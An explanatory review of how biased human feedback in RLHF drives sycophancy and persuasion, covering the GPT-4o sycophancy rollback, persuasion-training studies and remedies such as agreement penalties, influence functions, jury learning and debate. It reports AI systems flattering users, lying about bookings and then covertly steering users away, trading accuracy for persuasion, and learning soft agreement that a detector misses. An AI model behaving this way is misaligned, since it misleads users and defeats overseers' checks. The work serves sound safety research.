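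The team also tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing ordinary preference labels, including HH-RLHF, into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful replies, perhaps because those labels mostly concerned other kinds of conversation. It did improve the assistant's test scores, which could give a developer false confidence. The team then had GPT-4o mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. In the booking scenario, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from making them, which is harder to detect.

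The researchers programmed the simulated users to reward bad replies, so the experiments show how training responds to such ratings, not how many people would give them. One scenario assumed that users who followed harmful advice would have a good experience, an assumption the researchers call unrealistic. The models were small by current standards, although the harmful behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues found evidence with real people that training can produce more convincing wrong answers, but their study did not involve targeting individuals.

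Paid labellers are harder to target than users. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the labeller who will judge its answer, so it can learn only the tricks that work on labellers in general. But when labellers hold the conversations themselves, as in author-coupled labelling, their messages may reveal their opinions, mood and writing style, and the model can learn to adapt its answers to all of these.

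### What went wrong with GPT-4o?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had responded to the model's behaviour by changing its standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours.

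The update included the new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and fresher data. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

That could happen without any change in the labels. Suppose the primary signal scores corrections 0.5 points above agreeing answers, and users' ratings score agreeing answers 0.4 points above corrections. If the primary signal gets 70% of the weight and users' ratings get 30%, corrections lead by 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.23 points, and training makes agreement rarer. If the primary signal's weight falls to 40%, agreeing answers lead by 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.04 points, and training makes agreement more common.

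OpenAI's checks before the release didn't prevent it. Automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody specifically flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. OpenAI released the new version because users had responded well.

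The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The expert testers came closer to noticing the problem, perhaps because they were judging the model's behaviour instead of enjoying its answers.

OpenAI's first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help if people come to regret flattering advice, but less if they never find out what was wrong with it.

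The episode is the clearest real-world sign that user approval can push a widely used assistant towards sycophancy, but it is weak evidence about the size of the effect. OpenAI changed several things at once, and its account doesn't describe a version of the model in which only the user ratings were new. The account also doesn't cover whether some groups of users rewarded agreement more than others.

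### Training a model to change minds

A developer could measure what people believe before and after reading each answer and reward the change, instead of asking which answer they like. An answer that agrees with the parent about sugar may please them but leaves their belief unchanged. To change the parent's mind, the model has to contradict them. Training for approval therefore tends to encourage sycophancy, whereas training for belief change encourages persuasion, and neither directly rewards the truth.

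*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of persuasive chatbots. It tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. The researchers had trained some of the models specifically to persuade. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as best-of-N with a fine-tuned model and a second model as the judge.

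Training and prompting affected a model's persuasiveness far more than its size did. Kobi Hackenburg says in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that very small, widely available models can become as persuasive as huge proprietary ones. Companies other than the richest could therefore train persuasive models too.

In the preprint *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), where the training made models more persuasive, it also made them put more information into their messages. Messages with more information were strongly associated with larger changes in opinion, which suggests that the training worked by adding information. But the factors that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so this persuasion may be less rational than it sounds.

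Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims that models made in about 91,000 conversations, and rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. That is roughly five claims per conversation, so an average conversation would contain about one that failed this test. A reader can't easily check many figures during a chat, and may take the use of so many as a sign of expertise.

The false claims may not be what changed people's minds. A model pushed to supply more facts may run out of accurate ones, so the errors could be a by-product of packing in more claims. In that case, developers could train a model to be both persuasive and accurate by adding a penalty for false claims. But if false claims are more persuasive than true ones, the penalty would make the model less persuasive, and a developer who cared only about persuasion would have a reason to leave it out.

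Dalmiere and colleagues examined which stage of training makes a model persuasive. They began with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write more persuasive text, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments from an Anthropic dataset. Finally, they trained it on preference pairs, each containing two arguments for the same claim.

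The dataset contains readers' ratings of each claim before and after they read an argument. In each pair, the argument followed by the larger rise counted as the winner, so the pairs don't record which argument readers liked. The team kept only pairs in which the rises differed by more than two points.

In a test of the results, 835 Americans each read texts on ten political issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico, and gave their position before and after reading each one. The models adapted their texts to each reader's background and values.

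| Source of the texts | Average change in position |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Model trained on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| The same model, then trained on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same model, then trained on preference pairs | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Imitating persuasive arguments clearly helped, but preference training added almost nothing. This doesn't prove that preference training is harmless, because participants varied so much that its true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between a loss of 0.05 and a gain of 0.06. A gain of 0.06 would be close to the 0.076 that imitation added. The preference pairs also came from the same dataset as the arguments, so the model may already have learned most of what it could from the pairs.

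There are other reasons to be cautious about the study. It wasn't preregistered, meaning the team didn't publish its analysis plan in advance. In a follow-up analysis that takes participants' initial attitudes into account, the preference-trained model did an estimated 0.12 worse than its predecessor for a typical participant, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly equal averages in the table. GPT-4 was instructed to persuade but did no better than neutral text, whereas earlier studies found it quite persuasive.

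Rewarding belief change prevents labellers from making an argument look effective merely because they already agreed with it. But their characteristics still affect the reward. On a 100-point scale, someone who starts at 95 can rise by at most five points, while someone who starts at 40 can rise by 60. The reward would therefore depend mostly on people who are undecided or opposed, and among them on those who change their minds easily.

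If different people read the two arguments in one of Dalmiere and colleagues' preference pairs, one argument may have won only because its reader was easier to persuade. A developer could reduce this error by averaging over many readers for each argument. But the model would still learn what works on those readers, and if most of them respond more to fear than to evidence, it would learn to appeal to fear.

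## Which changes to labelling reduce the bias?

Several of the proposed remedies work well when a prompt has a right answer but badly when it doesn't. For example, correcting labellers who believe the sugar myth makes the labels more accurate. But the dispute over the car ban has no right answer, so a developer who "corrects" one camp is taking the other's side.

### Error or perspective?

Treating differences between labellers as error is most justified when the model's answers draw on knowledge the labellers lack. AISI lists idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in human supervision. For example, whether an answer about a drug dose is safe doesn't depend on what labellers think of it. If a labeller prefers a dangerous answer because it sounds confident, that preference isn't worth preserving, and a model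 trained on it could hurt people who had no part in the labelling.

Xu and colleagues, by contrast, argue that variation in labels reflects the diversity of human values, and that developers should preserve it for its own sake. One labeller cares most about accuracy, another about brevity or empathy, and a merged label hides these differences. They cite Zhang and colleagues, who found disagreement in over 30% of the examples in two preference datasets and thought that fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure annotation error. A developer who treats all disagreement as noise would therefore mostly discard real preferences.

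That figure doesn't measure how many labels reflect false beliefs. Xu and colleagues describe annotation errors as labels given for invalid reasons, such as carelessness, misread instructions or a faulty interface. A label from someone who follows the instructions carefully but believes the sugar myth isn't an error by that description, even though it trains the reward model on a false belief.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, suggests deciding question by question. Labellers can extend the developer's own judgement to new cases, provide evidence, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. These are Coyne's examples, with the labelling that would suit each:

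| Question | What labellers provide | Whom to recruit | What to do with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Look for the right answer; a majority verdict may do |
| Is it offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about community standards | A representative sample | Keep the percentages on each side |
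| Should the assistant say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | Authority | A random, representative group | Settle it by a fair procedure, such as majority rule |
| Should the tone be excited or neutral? | An extension of the developer's judgement | People likely to judge as the developer would | Let the developer decide |

If a pool of labellers is meant to represent the public, removing people for disagreeing with the developer can make it less representative, so developers shouldn't do this. Removing inconsistent labellers can also change majority verdicts, as happened with the harm ratings in PluriHarms.

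One persuasive answer can raise several of these questions. The figures in the warranty answer are either right or wrong, but people can reasonably disagree about how much emotional pressure an assistant may use. Coyne recommends collecting a separate label for each quality. This costs more, and somebody still has to decide how much each quality counts towards the final score.

### Changing the question

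Toledo, Gretz and colleagues at IBM tried to keep labellers' opinions on a topic from affecting how they judged arguments about it. For *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), they collected about 6,300 short arguments on topics such as gambling and flu vaccination. In one task, labellers saw two arguments for the same side and said which most people would prefer. In another, they saw a single argument and said whether they would recommend it to a friend preparing a speech, "disregarding your own opinion on the topic".

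Average agreement between labellers (kappa) was 0.42 for the pairs and 0.10 for the single arguments. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) repeated the single-argument task with 30,497 arguments and got 0.12. In both studies labellers agreed much more on which side an argument supported (0.69 and 0.83), so they seem to have read the arguments.

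The higher agreement on pairs may have little to do with the arguments sharing a stance. Comparing two arguments is easier than judging one alone, and Toledo and colleagues used only pairs whose single-argument scores differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Labellers with the same bias will also agree with each other, so higher agreement doesn't show that bias fell. To measure the effect on bias, researchers would need to know labellers' opinions and give them both same-side and opposite-side pairs, or ask the question with and without the instruction to disregard their opinion.

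In principle, pairing essays that take the same stance should remove most self-agreement. If both essays support the car ban, a labeller's opinion of the ban gives them little reason to prefer either. Some bias could remain, since opponents might choose the more moderate essay and supporters the bolder one.

The drawback of this method is that the labels no longer show how the two sides compare. A developer could add ten points to the score of every essay that supports the ban, and the scores would fit the same-side labels exactly as well. To compare the sides, the reward model would have to rely on what it learned from other prompts or from the language model it was built on. That may be acceptable for the car ban, where the developer doesn't want labellers to pick a side. For the sugar myth, though, the method removes the comparisons that could teach the model to correct the parent.

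Telling labellers to disregard their opinions is easy and can be done for any pair of answers, but people may not know how far their opinions affect them. Some evidence suggests that wording and training can change preference labels. In experiments reported in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, people compared short routes taken by a vehicle that earned points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. Rewording the question moved their choices towards the rule the researchers wanted, but the change was significant only in some settings. Training people to follow the rule worked better, but the effect disappeared when they had to apply it in a new domain, perhaps because the task was too tiring. The experiments didn't involve political convictions, so the effect on labels for persuasive text could be quite different.

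### Changing who labels

AISI asks in its agenda whether it would help to weight labels by confidence, pool several people's judgements, let labellers discuss their preferences first, or give them more time. The agenda doesn't list recruiting a balanced group of labellers or having different people write the prompts and do the labelling, although these two changes target labellers' beliefs most directly.

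Xu and colleagues recommend recruiting labellers using methods from survey research, by defining a target population, setting quotas for different groups, and recording enough about labellers to reweight their answers later. In a pool of 80 supporters and 20 opponents of the car ban, giving each opponent four times the weight brings the result back to 50:50. The estimate becomes less precise, because the 100 weighted labellers provide only as much information as 64 equally weighted ones. The developer also has to record labellers' opinions as well as their demographics, and balancing the camps does not remove any bias they share.

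So far, Shapira and colleagues have only conjectured that having different people write the prompts and label the responses would reduce the bias. This change would slow down live conversations and would not correct misconceptions that many people share.

Pooling labels removes random errors but makes shared errors worse. If five people each have a 60% chance of choosing the right answer and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 68% of the time. With 101 people, it is right about 98% of the time. But if a persuasive wrong answer lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. In that case, paying for more labels per comparison would make developers more certain of the wrong answer.

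According to AISI, a developer could use confidence weighting to give less weight either to choices that a labeller was unsure about or to labellers whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The first method only requires labellers to report how sure they are, but it assumes that surer choices are more often right, and persuasive text may well make people confident without making them correct. The second also requires questions with known answers, which are hard to find for disputes about values.

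Gretz and colleagues tested a related method, which gives more weight to labellers who agree more with the others. When this method and simple averaging ranked a pair of arguments differently, other labellers who compared the pair directly agreed with the weighted ranking 59% of the time. But these labellers came from a group that IBM had selected for agreeing with others in past tasks, so the test may have favoured the method. The weighting could also increase the bias when most labellers share a view. In a pool of 80 supporters of the car ban and 20 opponents, supporters would agree with most of the pool and could therefore get more weight. If each supporter had twice the weight of an opponent, the essay for the ban would win 62% of the vote, compared with 59% without weighting.

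AISI cites research from outside AI suggesting that discussion can make groups considerably more accurate, but it takes several people's time for each label. Labellers in the dark-pattern audit agreed more after discussion, though they may only have settled on a convention. A confident colleague could also sway the group, much as a confident answer can sway a single labeller.

With a fixed budget, doubling the time per label halves the number of labels. AISI asks whether the extra reflection is worth that loss, and whether people can learn how much time to spend on a choice. In theory, they should decide quickly when a choice is very easy or very hard, because more thought won't help much. A few extra minutes might let a labeller check how long a product's warranty lasts, but rereading an answer won't reveal what it left out.

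### Finding biased labels

Developers can also look for biased labels after collecting them. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, start with a small set of comparisons that they trust. For each training label, they estimate how the reward model's error on this trusted set would change if the label counted slightly more:

$$\text{influence of label } i = -\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

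Here $\nabla \ell_i$ is how the penalty for label $i$ changes with the reward model's parameters, and $\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}$ is the same for the trusted set. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the overall training penalty curves. A positive result means giving the label more weight would make the reward model worse on the trusted set, so the label is suspicious.

To test the method, the team took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and reversed about 4% of the labels so that they favoured the more sycophantic answer. The trusted set contained 171 comparisons in which the preferred answer was helpful and not sycophantic. The method scored 0.711 at finding the reversed labels. This score is the chance that the method ranks a random reversed label as more suspicious than a random unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. Other methods that rank labels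 by suspicion scored about 0.6. In a similar test with labels that favoured longer answers, influence functions scored 0.8.

A score of 0.711 still means many false alarms. At roughly that score, a developer could set a threshold that catches half of the reversed labels and wrongly flags 20% of the others. Out of 15,000 labels, that would be about 310 correct flags and 2,900 false ones. Some of the "false" ones may deserve attention, since HH-RLHF already leaned towards agreement before the team reversed any labels. But a developer who deleted every flagged label would lose a lot of ordinary data.

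The researchers themselves also reversed the labels, in pairs where one answer was more sycophantic than the other. Real labellers' bias might appear in pairs where the difference is less obvious, which would make it harder to detect.

The computation is practical, taking about 11 hours for 100,000 labels, and around 50 trusted comparisons were enough. Choosing those comparisons is harder. When the team used a trusted set of helpful but long answers to look for length bias, the score fell to 0.202, far worse than guessing. The people who choose the trusted set therefore effectively decide what counts as bias. They can consult the medical evidence on the sugar myth, but on the car ban, a trusted set that favoured one side would make the other side's labels look suspicious.

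### Keeping labellers distinct

Jury learning does not require anyone to decide which labels are wrong. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that learns to predict how each labeller in a dataset would judge a new text. The developer then decides who should sit on a jury, for example six supporters of the car ban and six opponents. The system repeatedly draws a jury that fits this description and averages its members' predicted votes. The final verdict is the median of these averages, so a few unusual juries have little effect.

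A jury can be evenly split even when the dataset has 80 supporters and 20 opponents. But this adds no information about opponents. The same 20 people would fill all the opponents' seats, so if they were unusual, the juries would be too. The method needs enough labels from each person to predict their votes, and it can't correct an error that every juror would make.

Gordon and colleagues designed jury learning to classify texts, such as toxic comments. To use it in RLHF, a developer could have the jury choose between two answers and train the reward model on the jury's verdicts or on the predicted split in its votes. The reward model's measured performance may then look worse. In a passage that Coyne quotes, Gordon and colleagues say that properly accounting for minority groups' labels reduces a toxicity classifier's performance. They take this as a sign that no classifier can satisfy everyone,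 so developers have to choose whose judgement to follow. Developers who use jury learning still have to make that choice, but they make it explicitly.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) try to find out what labellers are rewarding. Sharma and colleagues had to list 23 features before measuring which ones predicted labels, so they could have missed a tactic nobody had thought of. Movva and colleagues instead use a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that describes each text using a few features from a large set. As described in an earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, the method starts from numerical representations of the answers, finds features that people can interpret, and selects those that predict the labels. One such feature was "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers".

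Across seven datasets, a small number of these features accounted for most of the preference signal. In the earlier version, 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of it in six datasets. If appeals to guilt were among the features, a developer could see that labellers rewarded them and look at the relevant comparisons.

The method also separates what a dataset can measure from what its labellers prefer. If the two responses in each pair never differed in their appeals to guilt, the developer would know to collect pairs that do.

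*What's In My Human Feedback?* says its method can help with personalisation, but the method doesn't by itself separate one labeller from another. Finding out whose beliefs lie behind a preference requires data on individual labellers. Someone also has to judge whether a feature is harmful, because a preference for confident wording might be reasonable when the answers are right but a bias when they are wrong.

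### Penalising agreement

A developer can leave the labels alone and correct the reward during training. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty when an answer agrees with a user's false belief:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(y) = r(y) - \lambda A(y)$$

$A(y)$ is 1 if the answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty $\lambda$ is just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common:

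$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

As before, $\beta$ is the optimisation strength. The average of $e^{\beta r}$ is $m_1$ over the starting model's agreeing answers and $m_0$ over its corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase in agreement, this one changes the result of ordinary RLHF the least.

When 60% of labellers believed the sugar myth, every answer that agreed with the parent scored 0.41 points higher than every correction. With a penalty equal to that gap, the model's rate of agreement with the parent stays at 30% instead of rising to 76%.

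The formula also works in the earlier case, where strong optimisation raised agreement to 75% even though agreeing answers scored lower than corrections on average. A penalty based on average scores would have been zero. At an optimisation strength of 5, the formula gives a penalty of 0.38, which holds agreement at 30%.

The penalty only prevents an increase, so a model that agreed with the parent too often before RLHF will continue to do so. Because calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty that prevents an increase on average. Agreement could therefore still rise for some misconceptions if it fell for others.

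A bigger difficulty is that the method needs a reliable detector of agreement and a way to tell which beliefs are false. The detector could be a language model, a small classifier, or a probe that reads the trained model's internal activity. Shapira and colleagues point out that users often only imply their views, and that it can be hard to tell neutrality from soft endorsement. During training, the model will also tend to learn forms of agreement that the detector misses.

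Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers agree openly with the parent. Another 10% agree softly, for example by saying "many parents notice the same thing", and the detector counts these as neutral. With the same score gap and an optimisation strength of 5, a penalty calculated from the detector's output keeps open agreement at 20%, so the detector's output doesn't change. But soft agreement rises from 10% to 42%, which raises total agreement from 30% to 62%.

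Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their minimal penalty in training. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward when choosing the best of several answers. It is unclear how well the minimal penalty would preserve the other benefits of RLHF. It also wouldn't reduce biases unrelated to agreeing with the user, such as a preference for text that uses guilt or false urgency. The penalty doesn't apply to value questions, where no belief is plainly false.

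### Two advisers instead of one

Labellers might resist a persuasive answer better if another AI system argued against it. Rahman and colleagues tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They screened 650 people for their beliefs and chose 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. The participants judged the truth of claims from a set of 121, which included a comparison of cloth and surgical masks.

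Participants first gave their own verdict and how confident they were. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the participant could question both. In the others, a single copy argued for one side, chosen at random. All the AI advisers could cite reference sources. Participants then gave a final verdict. There were 448 sessions of each kind, and these are the shares of correct verdicts:

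| Participants | Debate, before and after | Single adviser, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |

After a debate, mainstream participants were right 15.2 percentage points more often than after hearing a single adviser. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and was not statistically significant. Mainstream participants abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

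The study doesn't establish that debate reduces bias from prior beliefs. The two groups started only about two points apart, so their general views on COVID-19 had little effect on how well they judged these claims. Debate helped both groups by about seven points and left them still about two points apart, which suggests that it mostly corrected errors they shared. With the single adviser, the mainstream group did worse than the sceptics, but the evidence that debate closed this gap was weak (p = 0.13).

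The comparison also depends on how often the single adviser is right. In the published breakdown, participants were correct about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If people responded the same way to a better adviser, they would be as accurate with one that was right about 70% of the time as they were with the debates. An ordinary assistant may well be right more often than that on everyday questions. Debate would be most useful on questions where the assistant is often wrong or has learned to mislead.

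This experiment also differs from preference labelling because participants judged whether a claim was true, not which of two answers they preferred. The debaters relied mainly on conflicting evidence and rarely on emotional appeals, so the study is weak evidence of how people would cope with a manipulative debater. AISI describes earlier human experiments in which dishonest debaters won by using ambiguous language or arguments with hard-to-find flaws.

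Debate sessions also took about 11 minutes each, so 100,000 labels would take more than 18,000 hours. Debate didn't make people's confidence very reliable either. The team measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Participants scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after a single adviser. If these confidence ratings are read as probabilities, someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, so weighting the labels by confidence would have been risky even after a debate.

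### Do AI judges avoid the problem?

Rahman and colleagues also replaced the human judges with language models. After debates, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, about as often as the participants. When they gave it a participant's demographic profile and COVID-19 beliefs, its accuracy rose to 77.3%, or 78.5% if the debaters knew the profile too. It's not obvious why imitating a person with strong beliefs would make a model more accurate.

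The models with profiles don't seem to have imitated people very closely. After debates, they gave the same verdict as the matching person 66.1% of the time. Two judges who were right 70% and 78% of the time would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. So these models may be useful for checking facts, but they are a poor way to find out how people with certain beliefs would label text.

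Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for using non-human feedback, because it could avoid labellers' biases. One approach is constitutional AI, in which developers write principles and a language model uses them to judge answers. This is much cheaper than human labelling, and Coyne cites early studies in which AI feedback did about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better.

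But people still influence the result. In Coyne's account, the principles reflect the developers' preferences, and the model interprets them based on its training text. If that text often treats confident writing as expert writing, an AI judge may do the same. Having a representative group of people write the principles, as collective constitutional AI does, would address the influence of developers' preferences but not that of the training text. AI judges also have their own biases, such as reacting more strongly than people do to authorship labels.

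Replacing a varied pool of labellers with one model also makes errors more uniform. Human labellers with different beliefs make some different mistakes, which can cancel out or show up as disagreement. A thousand labels from the same model are closer to a thousand labels from one person. If that model overrates a certain kind of flattery, it will do so throughout the dataset, and the developer will have no dissenting labels to reveal the problem.
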